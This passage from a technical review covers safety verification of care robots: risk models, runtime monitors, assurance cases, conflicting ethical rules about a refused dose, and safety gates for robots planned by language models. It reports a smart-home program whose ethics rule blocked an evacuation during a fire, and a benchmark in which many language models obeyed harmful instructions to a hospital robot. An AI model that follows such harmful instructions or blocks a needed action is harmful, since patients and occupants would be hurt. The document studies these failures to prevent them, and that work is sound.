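The constant c₀ determines how much weight the initial estimate gets, and older observations get less weight than recent ones. Suppose engineers expect a snag in 10% of movements and set c₀ to 10. The robot makes five movements, and the garment snags on the last two. If all observations count equally, the share of movements with a snag is 0.4 and the new estimate is 0.20. If each observation counts half as much as the one after it, the weighted share is 0.77 and the new estimate is 0.32. When a calculated risk exceeds a threshold, the robot slows down and uses less force, or stops.

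Rafiq and colleagues evaluated their formulas over ranges of values but did not run a physical trial of this controller. They found that reliable help from the user can compensate for poor recovery by the robot, and vice versa. They also report that better detection sharply reduces the probability of an undetected snag.

These results do not establish that the robot meets H1 or H2. In the evaluation, a probability of undetected snags below 50% counts as safe, but every undetected snag in the model leads to an aborted task, so H1 requires this probability to be below 10%. H2 is too weak because the printed program lets the robot start again after an abort. With the published settings, the robot eventually completes the task with probability 1, however often it aborts first. The time limit in H5 avoids this problem.

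The formula for undetected snags also has a flaw that matters if a robot relies on it:

(100p₂p₃ + 98p₂ − 99) / (88p₂ − 100)

p₃ is the probability that the robot keeps monitoring a possible snag without acting. The article describes the risk as increasing with p₃, but in the formula it decreases. With p₂ = 0.9, the result is 0.52 when p₃ is 0, 0.09 when p₃ is 0.1, and −0.35 when p₃ is 0.2, which cannot be a probability. Engineers should therefore test such a formula against the original model and program the robot to reject estimates outside the range where the formula is valid.

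### How much a better sensor helps

Designers can also use a probabilistic model to choose a sensor before they build the robot. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light, which controls mildew but harms human eyes. An earlier hazard analysis had found that the riskiest situation was a person approaching from the side while the robot moves between rows.

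The team modelled the person, the robot and its detection system as three state machines that advance with a common clock. The person can approach through an outer zone more than 7 m from the robot and a middle zone of 3 to 7 m. If the system detects her in either zone, the robot pauses. The model counts anyone within 3 m as injured. The team then varied the quality of the detection system and compared the probability of injury:

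| Detection system | Detection probability, outer zone | Detection probability, middle zone | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or broken | 0 | 0 | None |
| Normal | 0.4 | 0.7 | About 10 times |
| High performance | 0.99 | 0.99 | About 100 times |

The two reductions correspond to the first two safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, an industrial standard that grades safety functions by how much they reduce risk. People who knew about the danger were also less likely to be injured, but awareness alone did not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

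The method is more useful than the particular figures, because the team set the detection and approach probabilities itself. The property concerns the probability that the person is in danger at one particular clock tick. To find the risk for a whole night, the team would have to remove the tick from the formula. The model also treats detections as independent, although a dirty lens could hide the person in both zones.

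The same comparison for the medication robot gives 0.05 unnoticed misses per dose without a camera, 0.005 with a camera whose detection rate is 0.9, and 0.0005 with one whose rate is 0.99. In the steamy kitchen, the figure stays at 0.032 if the camera is improved only for clear air, so an extractor fan might help more there.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A proof made before delivery can rely on assumptions that later become false. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out that engineers cannot confirm assumptions about the environment until they know which environment the system will work in. The paper therefore combines a proof before delivery with a monitor that checks the assumptions at runtime.

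The earlier proof about the light barrier relied on three assumptions. A monitor could check them as follows:

| Assumption | Check during operation | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows when the dose is due | Compare its clock and prescription with the pharmacy's server every hour | A change that the doctor has not yet entered |
| The light barrier reports a tablet only if one has fallen | Make sure the beam is clear before each turn | Powder that falls during the turn |
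| Every message reaches the carer | Wait five minutes for the carer to confirm | A carer who confirms without reading |

If the third check fails because the data link is dead, the robot cannot report the failure over that link, so it also needs an alarm in the home.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a standard scheme in which a monitor's verdict is true, false or unknown. If the tablet has not arrived by 08:10, the verdict on the 30-minute deadline is still unknown. Missing data can also leave a verdict unknown. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) lets engineers add assumptions so that a monitor can reach more precise verdicts from imprecise or missing inputs. Suppose the camera fails for five minutes and the tablet disappears from the tray in that time. If engineers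 add the assumption that the patient is alone, the monitor can conclude that she removed the tablet, but not whether she swallowed it. If a grandchild is visiting, the assumption is false and someone other than the patient may have removed the tablet.

Some monitors can also intervene. In *ROSMonitoring in Action*, Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) built one for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used platform that connects the programs in a robot. Their monitor intercepts long-running tasks, called actions. If a request would break a rule, the monitor rejects it before it reaches the program that would carry it out. Once that program has accepted a task, the monitor has to send a cancellation to stop it, because blocking progress messages would only hide the task from the program that requested it while the robot carried on.

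In a test on a simulated mobile robot carrying a box, the monitor kept the gripper closed when a command to open it came during the journey, and the robot drove on. Without the monitor, the same command made the robot drop the box. In a benchmark of very short tasks, the median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor, although the median delay was only about 5 to 17 milliseconds per task. This delay hardly matters for a robot that releases two tablets a day. It matters more that the monitor intervenes before a tablet is released, because it can reject a second release of drug A but cannot retrieve a tablet that has already fallen.

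### A separate safety layer and the problem with stopping

A small program with authority over the rest of a robot is easier to verify than all of the robot's software. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies this idea to a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary ROS software plans the route, while a separate agent, written in Gwendolen, stops the robot if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. A component between the two normally passes on movement commands, but replaces them with commands for zero speed when the agent requests a stop.

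The team used AJPF to prove that if the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. Like the earlier belief properties, this one sets no deadline, although the original requirement included the word "immediately". It does not establish that the wheels have stopped. The team also verified a model of the component that overrides movement commands. In laboratory tests, people moved obstacles into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the limit.

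The two layers share a laser scanner, a computer and the robot's body. If the scanner misses an obstacle, the planner may drive towards it without triggering the safety agent. Benjumea and colleagues aim to separate the layers completely and recommend redundant sensors. The medication robot would need the same separation, since a second program using the same misted camera would make the same error as the first.

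They also warn that stopping does not guarantee safety, for example if the robot stops near a hazard. For a robot that supplies medicine, stopping can itself cause harm. If the monitor finds the light barrier blocked at 07:59 and prevents the release, it avoids an unnoticed jam but leaves the patient without drug A.

The robot therefore needs a fallback with its own deadline. It could message the carer at once and, if nobody confirms by 08:30, call a nurse and sound an alarm in the home. If the robot cannot determine whether it has already released a dose, the safer action depends on the drug. Withholding a tablet makes sense if a double dose is dangerous and a few hours' delay is harmless, but for another drug a delay may be more dangerous than a double dose. A pharmacist should decide this for each drug in advance.

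### Connecting requirements, proofs and evidence

Engineers can use an assurance case to record how these results support each other. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) defines an assurance case as a report that supports a specific claim about a system's requirements with evidence and structured arguments. For the medication robot, one claim might be that at most 1% of doses go missing unnoticed. The evidence would include the Markov model, the measured detection rate and the test results for the monitor.

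In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues propose keeping an assurance case up to date throughout a system's life. Their software turns each PRISM property into a goal in the case and links that goal to the property's formula and result. When an engineer saves a changed property file, the software runs PRISM again and rebuilds the argument.

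During operation, monitors would reopen a goal if an assumption failed or confidence fell below a set level. After a change, an impact analysis would classify goals as valid, invalid or uncertain, and the team would renew evidence according to its cost and importance for safety. So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part used during design, and engineers still manually add the tags that would connect goals to monitors.

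Automatic links also do not ensure that a goal's description matches its formula. In the team's example, an inspection robot must enter an emergency mode whenever radiation becomes critical. The formula, P≥1[F(*critical* ∧ *emergency mode*)], only requires critical radiation and emergency mode to coincide once. Gleirscher and Calinescu's published formulas have the same weakness. A person therefore has to compare the wording of each goal with its formula.

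### What to renew after a change

Each kind of change to the medication robot affects different evidence:

| Evidence | New prescription | New camera | New version of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard table | Reassess severity and time limits | Add the new camera's ways of failing | Add any new functions |
| Formulas | Update drugs, doses and times | Keep | Keep, unless the robot's duties change |
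| Model-checking result | Keep if the check covered every prescription the robot accepts; otherwise repeat | Repeat if the camera sends new kinds of report | Repeat |
| Failure probabilities | Estimate missed doses again | Measure the detection rate again | Measure it again if the image software has changed |
| Monitors and fallback | Reset deadlines and reconsider when to withhold a dose | Retest every check that uses the camera | Retest whether the monitor can still block a release |

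*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a tool that can help limit rechecking by finding the part of an assurance case that an update affects. Goals that the update affects only indirectly may not need another check if the directly affected results stay the same. For example, if the new camera also detects 90% of missed doses, nobody has to recalculate the figure of 0.005.

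*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an updated component may need only local checks if it keeps to the same interface contract. For the camera, that contract has to cover how reliably it detects missed doses as well as the form of its reports. New image software may still send "taken" or "not taken" but detect fewer missed doses. The logical proof about the program would remain valid, but a missed dose would be more likely to go unnoticed.

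A change can also affect evidence about a part that has not itself changed. If the doctor moves drug A from 08:00 to 22:00, the same camera now has to work in a dark room, so the team has to measure its detection rate again.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests introducing an update in stages when its effect is hard to predict, especially with machine learning. A team could first install new image software in ten homes for a month while carers check every dose. At two doses a day, that gives 600 doses, of which patients would miss about 30 at the assumed rate of 5%. The camera should detect 27 of these if its detection rate is 0.9, and 24 if it is 0.8. A difference of three could easily be due to chance, so the team would need more homes or more time before relying on the 0.9 rate.

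## Whether the properties are the right ones: values, refusal and conflicting duties

One of the medication robot's formulas requires it to alert the carer if the camera has not confirmed within 30 minutes that the patient took her tablet. A team could prove this property, measure the camera's detection rate and monitor the data link. But a robot that passes all these checks will still alert the carer if the patient has decided against the tablet and does not want the carer to know.

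Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, while validation establishes that the specification expresses what people want. Winikoff's medication formula fails validation because it forbids any release when a patient has two prescriptions. People agree on mistakes like this once someone points them out. Properties about refusal are harder to validate, because people can understand a formula and still disagree about whether the robot should satisfy it.

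### The smart home that would not evacuate

In machine ethics, the study of programs that reason about right and wrong, designers commonly respond to such disagreement by collecting the stakeholders' values, writing them into the program in an explicit order and having the stakeholders sign off the result. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) draw on a system they had worked on themselves to argue that this process does not make the program correct by construction and that further verification is still needed.

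The system controls a smart home that can turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. There is a fire, and it is dark. The program knows four facts about cause and effect:

- The lights are on if the program turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the program attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

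Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The program has four options:

| Option | Do people get out? | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No | 0 |
| Lights only | No | −1 |
| Evacuation attempt only | No, they cannot see | 0 |
| Lights and evacuation attempt | Yes | 9 |

The last option is obviously right, but the program rejected it. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. The principle requires a positive total, which this option has. It also forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. In the program, this rule reads

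(x causes y and u(x) < 0) → u(y) < 0

where u is the utility. One thing causes another if both are true and the second would be false without the first. If the lights were off, people could not see, so they would not leave and would not be safe. The lights being on, at −1, therefore causes safety, at 10, and the rule makes the plan impermissible. The size of the benefit is irrelevant, because this rule does not weigh one utility against another.

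Stakeholders would probably have approved every line of this specification, because electricity costs a little, lives are worth much more, and most people dislike the idea of doing harm as a means to an end. The developers had not foreseen what the lines implied together. The simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print also breaks a second condition, which they do not mention. The principle requires that no intended consequence has a negative utility, but the model lists "lights on", which has a negative utility, as the intended consequence of turning on the lights.

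The developers could not at first agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate, later consequence of the lights being on. Nobody's safety depends on the electricity being used, so the action no longer breaks the rule. This works, but it is slightly uncomfortable that splitting one event into two in the model changes the verdict when nothing in the house is different.

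### Two classes of property

Dennis and Fisher conclude that ethical reasoning needs verification even where there is no agreed right answer, and they propose two classes of property. The first concerns the reasoning mechanism, and typically states that the program always chooses the least unethical option according to its ethical theory. Properties in the second class describe a scenario and the action people expect in it, to test whether the designers chose the right rules.

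Their example of the mechanism class is a robot that can intercept a person walking towards danger. It ranks its options by Asimov's three laws, which put human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's survival. The team used the MCAPL tools to check every way two or three options could compare under each law, and found that the robot chose an option that violated the third law only when every alternative violated the first or second. This proves that the program follows Asimov's order, but doesn't show whether that order is a good one.

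The example for the scenario class is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The team gave it different combinations of four landing sites, including an empty field and a field with people in it, and checked, for instance, that it would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. The smart home needed a property of this kind, requiring it always to attempt an evacuation in a fire, by day or night. A daytime test would have missed the problem because the lights would not have been needed.

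More rigorous questioning of people might have captured the right values for the smart home, but Dennis and Fisher argue that developers cannot always capture values in advance, because a system may have to learn them from its users after delivery. They suggest that such a system could recheck its ethics against standard scenarios whenever it learns something new, and raise a flag if a user's preferences appear contrary to standard ethics.

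That reply covers only systems that learn, and the smart home had fixed values. A better answer comes from their own example, in which the developers correctly ranked safety far above electricity and the error arose when the program combined those values with a rule. A single question about a fire at night would have revealed this error, whereas more interviews about what people value would not have.

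### EHAZOP: guide words for ethical hazards

Scenario properties have the same weakness as hazard lists, because somebody has to think of the scenario. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the guide words of hazard analysis to this problem. A group takes a function of an assistive robot and uses the guide words "more", "less", "early", "late", "opposite", "in addition" and "never" to ask what would happen if the function differed from the user's expectations. HAZOP compares behaviour with the designers' intention, so it finds no deviation in a robot that works exactly as designed. EHAZOP can find many in the same robot because it compares behaviour with what the user expects.

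The team tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, in the Robot House where the Care-O-bot studies took place. Ari was to remind the user about medication, offer a video call if she seemed lonely, and suggest stretching exercises after a period without movement. The discussion produced 21 hazard entries, some of which repeated the same hazard under different functions. Two of the hazards were missing from BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots. In one, the robot misjudges the user's mood from her face, and she begins to doubt her own feelings. In the other, she comes to see company as a remedy for something wrong.

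As evidence this is thin. The five participants were the paper's own authors, and they ran out of time before covering all the guide words and functions. They published no hazards for the medication reminder. Applied to the example robot's reminder, the method might give the following:

| Guide word | Difference from what the patient expects | Ethical hazard |
|---|---|---|
| More | The robot keeps reminding her after she has said no | Pressure on her decision |
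| In addition | It also tells the carer that she said no | Loss of privacy |
| Opposite | She expects a helpful prompt and hears a doctor's order | Misplaced trust in the robot's authority |
| Never | The reminders stop, and she no longer keeps track herself | Loss of independence |

The robot's reminder and intake formulas require the behaviour in the first two rows. EHAZOP can therefore expose a conflict between a safety property and a person's interests, but it has no severity ratings and no method for deciding which should take priority.

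### A patient who refuses a dose

At 08:05 the patient tells the robot that she does not want drug A today, and that it should stop asking and not tell the carer. To protect her health, the robot would remind her again or make a call, depending on what the drug does. To respect her autonomy, it would accept her answer, and to protect her privacy, it would not tell the carer.

Earlier steps of the analysis already treat refusal as a mistake. The table of human errors lists "she leaves the tablet in the tray" as an omission, without allowing that she may have chosen to leave it. *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes* reports that the literature has also traditionally discussed refusal as a form of missed dose, and so as an error in giving medication. Some researchers want to separate refusals from missed doses because the patient initiates a refusal, somebody did try to give her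 the drug, and an informed and competent person has a right to decline it.

Three reasonable rules now conflict. The robot must remind the user while a dose is outstanding, do as she asks, and report a missed dose to the carer.

| The robot's next step | Always remind | Obey the user | Report a missed dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminds her, tells nobody | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Reminds her and tells the carer | Kept | Broken | Kept |
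| Stays quiet, but tells the carer | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| Stays quiet and tells nobody | Broken | Kept | Broken |

No row satisfies all three rules, so the set is unrealisable. A tool can report this, but it cannot determine which rule the designers should weaken.

A similar conflict arose in the rules for ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that the robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during those four minutes. Another rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds soon after a fall and the person has refused help, the robot cannot obey both rules.

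A second check found that the rule forbade the robot to call help for unconscious people, who cannot assent. This was worse than the first problem because these people needed help most. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, and shortens it to one minute. This removes both problems, but after that minute the rule neither requires nor forbids the call, so the person's refusal is firmly protected for only 60 seconds.

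The medication robot must make the same distinction between a patient who refuses and one who does not answer. Silence at 08:05 may mean that she is asleep, has taken out her hearing aid or has collapsed. It also matters whether she knows what she is refusing. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, suggest that a home robot might check that a smoker understands the dangers and then let him smoke without further intervention. Similarly, the medication robot could explain once what drug A is for and then accept her answer. This suits a competent patient, but the robot cannot judge her competence, so someone else must assess it beforehand.

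Tools can help compare such rules with what people want. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a checker that flags a set of rules as insufficient if it still allows an undesirable behaviour, and as too restrictive if it prevents a desirable one. Somebody still has to list those behaviours, and people may disagree about whether "the robot tells nobody" is desirable or undesirable.

### What people say about refusal

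Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed residents, staff, relatives and bystanders about a nursing-home robot that would take residents to therapy. All groups agreed that the robot should accept a resident's refusal to go. As one relative put it, "It should motivate but not decide." Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade the person first. Priorities also changed when someone might get hurt. One carer said that safety comes first for residents who should not walk back alone because they cannot assess the danger.

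These interviews do not support one rule for every drug, because missing a mild painkiller is about as serious as missing therapy, while missing insulin is closer to walking off alone. The interviews were also with a small group at one nursing home, where staff are always nearby.

Approval can also depend on what people are asked. *Ethics 4.0* asked people to judge a robot or human nurse whose patient refuses medication. They found it more morally acceptable to respect the patient's wishes, and saw a nurse who did so as warmer, but they rated a nurse who put the patient's health first as more competent and trustworthy. A manufacturer could therefore arrive at a different specification depending on whether it asked customers which robot they trusted or which one behaved well.

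### A simulated robot with an adjustable character

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) uses simulation to compare several ways of programming a robot to respond to a medication dilemma. A resident postpones a medication reminder, then acknowledges it without taking the medicine. The robot can remind her again, report this to a care worker at once, or record it in a log that a care worker reviews several times a week.

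The robot has two built-in rules. It must not disobey the user, and it must report a resident who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. Virtue ethics judges actions by the character behind them and holds that people learn to act well from good examples. The robot's program imitates both ideas. Its examples are past cases with the opinions of a practitioner who had worked in elder care for more than ten years. Its character consists of three numbers that set how much it values autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk it accepts. The robot may break a rule only if similar cases support doing so and the action fits its character.

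Each action gets a score for autonomy. Obeying the resident scores 1, recording the missed dose 0.5, and reporting it −0.7. Each further reminder scores lower than the one before. The score for wellbeing is lower the more important the medicine is and the more doses the resident has already missed.

Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters in six cases. In the table, "reports at once" means reporting after the first acknowledgement that the resident does not act on.

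| Medicine and doses already missed | Autonomy, cautious | Autonomy, accepts risk | Balanced | Wellbeing, accepts risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low importance (painkiller), 0 | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then reports |
| Medium (blood pressure drug), 0 | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reports at once |
| High (insulin), 0 | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |
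| Low, 2 | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
| Medium, 2 | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |
| High, 2 | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |

A robot's character affects what it does when little is at stake, but not when a missed dose could be fatal. Although this seems sensible, the cautious robot that values autonomy behaves oddly. It will not risk merely recording a missed painkiller, so it reminds the resident again and again, which shows them little respect.

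Two ethicists rated each robot in each case from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Of the 48 ratings, 47 were 3 or higher, and the other was a 2 for the balanced robot that kept asking a resident to take a painkiller. The ratings support the robots' values less than they appear to, because the ethicists had to take into account each robot's character, rules and expert advice. One ethicist marked down two robots for reporting a missed blood pressure drug, reasoning that characters so devoted to autonomy should have overridden the experts. That is a judgement about whether the robots acted in character, which is closer to verification than to validation.

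The simulated resident also never openly refuses. She repeatedly postpones and acknowledges, and the scoring is based on the assumption that she means to miss the dose. If she has forgotten, recording the missed dose does nothing for her autonomy. Privacy is not one of the values, so the log counts as respectful even though a care worker will read it. Ramanayake and Nallur say they deliberately simplified the scenario and that the program is not ready for real use.

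### Four ways to settle a conflict

Designers can rank the rules in advance, weaken them step by step, let each home adjust the values, or pass the decision to a person. The verification team has to prove something different for each approach.

| Approach | What a team can verify | Who chooses the order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priorities | The robot breaks a rule only if every alternative breaks a more important one | Designers and stakeholders, before delivery |
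| Ordered specifications | How likely the robot is to succeed under each weaker version | The designer, from the versions that work well enough |
| Adjustable values | The robot's behaviour matches its settings | The home or patient, and whoever supplies the example cases |
| Referral to a person | The question reaches someone in time | That person, in each case |

Fixed priorities are the easiest to check, and often take the form of a rule with exceptions. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a robot opens the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed. It opens them even then if the user is highly distressed. The order of the exceptions ranks distress above privacy and privacy above obedience.

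The way such an order arranges exceptions can matter a great deal. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives nine rules for a rehabilitation robot and labels each part with the principles it serves or sacrifices. In one rule, the robot encourages a patient who stops exercising too early. If it has already encouraged her, it asks what she wants, and if she has physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. In the program, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply, so a patient who stops because of pain gets encouragement first. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and leave severe problems to another part of the robot. A correct proof that the program follows the rule would not show a physiotherapist whether the rule is acceptable.

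Ordered specifications suit requirements that a robot can meet to varying degrees. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* applies them to a home robot that should move slowly but reach a person quickly. Combining six speed limits with ten time limits gives 60 specifications. One specification is weaker than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. For each specification, PRISM calculates the probability of success from the worst starting position if the robot always takes the best action.

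The strictest version, with a speed of 1 and a time of 1, was impossible. With enough battery charge, three compromises worked acceptably: speed 4 and time 4, speed 3 and time 5, or speed 2 and time 6. None is weaker than the others, so the order does not rank them. The paper favours the slowest for safety, which is its authors' judgement rather than a PRISM result.

For the refused dose, a team could vary how many more reminders the robot may give and how much it may tell the carer, from nothing to "please ring her" to "she missed drug A". The team could then use PRISM to estimate how often a patient in danger gets help under each combination. The estimates would show how much an extra reminder or a fuller message helps, but not whether one more reminder is worse for the patient than a vague message to the carer.

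Adjustable values let a care home or a patient make that choice, but they add to the verification work. A proof for one setting does not cover the others, so the team has to verify every permitted setting or repeat the check after each change. Some wishes may also not match any available setting. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that no setting would make their robot report a missed painkiller at once but only record a missed blood pressure drug. A patient might want this if she dreads pain and dislikes the blood pressure drug's effects.

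A nurse can ask questions that a robot cannot, but in this case calling the nurse reveals the refusal, so the robot has already put health above privacy. After a pharmacist has explained the risks, the patient could agree in advance which drug refusals the robot may report and to whom. The team could then verify that the robot never sends a message outside that agreement.

The robot also needs a rule for when a nurse does not answer, so some order of priority has to be set before the first refusal. Calinescu and colleagues list agreement on such orders among the open challenges. If the people concerned cannot agree on the requirements, Calinescu and colleagues would rather cancel the project. They count that as a positive outcome because it prevents the deployment of a robot that could violate people's norms.

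## Robots planned by language models: generated hazard lists and safety contracts

The medication robot's program has a fixed set of plans, so a model checker can search every behaviour they produce. Some newer robots instead use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to requests in ordinary words. The language model writes a new plan for each request, as a list of actions or as code, so nobody can list the plans in advance. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that static analysis, which examines a plan without running it, works only on finite workflows specified beforehand. Static analysis therefore cannot verify plans that a language model generates during operation.

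Part of the earlier proof can still hold if engineers keep the verified program in charge of the dispenser and treat the language model's plan as an input that may contain anything. If the program blocks every second release of drug A, no plan can cause one. But the robot can also speak, and a generated plan could make it tell the patient to take another tablet from the spare packet in the kitchen. The medication formulas allow this because they cover only tablets from the dispenser.

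Engineers use language models both to write the robot's plan and to list the hazards that a check of the plan should rule out. Mistakes in the hazard list weaken the check that is meant to catch mistakes in the plan.

### Recognising danger in an action and in a plan

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models on 270 plainly harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, including one to give a patient medication labelled for someone else. Another model judged the responses and found that an average of 54.4% breached medical ethics, with rates for individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. The researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, so the same models might do better with it.

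A request for evening tablets is dangerous only in certain circumstances. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026) tested nine models on hazards of this kind. In the first test, a model read 1,000 descriptions of a household and an action, and judged whether each action was safe. Switching on a microwave, for example, is unsafe if there is a metal spoon inside. In the second, it planned 243 household tasks, such as making breakfast, in homes with an average of 96 objects and 12 possible hazards. A simulator carried out each plan and counted the hazards, including any that remained afterwards, such as a hot stove. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives each model's best result under any of five prompts.

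| Model | Single actions judged correctly | Unsafe actions recognised | Tasks completed without a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92.6% | 91.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 97.4% | 53.1% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 88.2% | 99.2% | 78.2% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 87.5% | 96.4% | 63.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.3% | 63.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.6% | 69.6% | 19.8% |

Farag and colleagues conclude that models can recognise unsafe actions in isolation but struggle to keep a long plan safe. Part of this gap arises because a longer plan gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that recognises each unsafe action with a probability of 0.918 has only about a 36% chance (0.918¹²) of recognising 12 in a row, if its mistakes are independent. Qwen3-32B avoided all hazards more often than this, in about half of its plans, because a plan need not encounter every hazard in the home. Its figure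 of 31.3% is lower because many of its plans also failed to complete the task.

Asking a model to review its own plan had mixed results. With GPT-5-mini, the share of plans without a hazard rose from 60.9% to 70.0%, but the share that completed the task fell from 79.8% to 60.9%. A medication robot with the same trade-off would fail to deliver tablets more often.

CAPSafe gives the models a complete and accurate description of the home, which no camera can provide. None of its 41 causes of hazards concerns medicines, and none of the nine models is newer than 2025. The scores are therefore useful evidence about planning, but they don't predict how a current model would handle a prescription.

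### SafeGate and a request at 17:00

At 17:00 the patient says, "Give me my evening tablets now." The record lists 10 mg of drug B for 20:00. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which would process this request in six stages.

**Stage 1: hazard analysis.** A language model receives the request, a description of the home, a profile of the user and a list of the robot's abilities. It looks for hazards at three levels, starting with the words alone, then adding the home and finally the person. At each level it considers four categories, which Obi and colleagues adapted from ISO 13482 and a general standard for machinery. "Operational" hazards arise when a task exceeds what the robot can do safely, and "consequential" ones when the action succeeds but leaves a danger behind. For this request,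 the 12 cells might contain the following:

| Category | Words alone | With the home | With the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | An early dose may follow too soon after the last one | The carer may already have given drug B by hand | The drug may make her dizzy while she is still walking about |
| Psychological | A refusal may feel like control | A visitor may hear about her medicines | She may be confused about the time |
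| Operational | "Evening tablets" does not name a drug | The clock may be wrong after a power cut | The robot may not recognise who is asking |
| Consequential | The robot may release drug B again at 20:00 | A grandchild may find the tablet in the tray | She may forget the early dose and ask again |

For each hazard, the model estimates its severity, whether anything can prevent it, and how certain the finding is. It also lists missing facts and marks the critical ones.

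In the second stage, binding, SafeGate links each hazard to a template from a human-written library. A template for overdoses, for instance, would have blanks for the drug and the maximum amount, and would include conditions that prevent the overdose.

In stage 3, the decision stage, a conventional program checks six rules in order, and the first one that fits determines the outcome. In these rules, "severe" means a severity of high or critical.

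| Order | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A severe hazard that nothing can prevent | Reject |
| 2 | A severe hazard that may or may not be preventable | Ask the user |
| 3 | A hazard without a template | Wait until someone adds a template |
| 4 | A critical missing fact | Ask the user |
| 5 | A critical hazard that the model is unsure about | Ask the user |
| 6 | None of these | Authorise |

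Nobody has told the robot whether drug B is safe three hours early, so the fourth rule should apply. But under SafeGate, the question would go to the patient, who may not know. A pharmacist should answer it, preferably in the record in advance. Suppose the pharmacist has written that the patient may take drug B from 17:00 if at least 20 hours have passed since her last dose. This replaces the formula that forbids drug B before 20:00, which would otherwise prevent the robot from releasing it now.

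**Stage 4: contract.** SafeGate combines the conditions from all the matching templates into a contract. An invariant must hold in every state, a guard must hold just before a particular action, and an abort condition stops the robot if it ever becomes true. A contract for this request could be:

| Type | Condition | What the robot relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | No more than 10 mg of drug B leaves the dispenser today | Light barrier and log |
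| Invariant | No drug A leaves the dispenser during this task | Light barrier and log |
| Guard before release | It is 17:00 or later, and at least 20 hours since her last dose of drug B | Clock and log |
| Guard before release | The doctor's current prescription includes 10 mg of drug B | Pharmacy's server |
| Guard before release | Nobody has given her drug B by hand today | Carer's answer |
| Guard before release | The patient is at the robot and the tray is empty | Camera |
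| Abort | Someone else reaches into the tray | Camera |

**Stage 5: checking the plan.** The planner, also a language model, receives the contract in ordinary words and writes a plan. A checker then steps through the plan and uses Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to test the contract in the state after each action. Suppose the planner takes the plural "tablets" literally and releases drug B twice. The second release breaks a guard because the tray is not empty beforehand, and it breaks an invariant because the total is 20 mg afterwards. The planner can try again, but SafeGate rejects the request after a set number of failures.

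In stage 6, a runtime monitor tests the same conditions while the robot acts. If a condition fails, the monitor halts the robot and blocks all remaining actions in the plan.

All three types of condition only forbid things, so a plan that does nothing satisfies the contract. The designers have to add a goal, for example that within five minutes drug B is in the tray or the patient has heard why it is not. They also need to keep the 10 mg limit in force after the task ends, or the robot could follow its normal schedule and release drug B again at 20:00.

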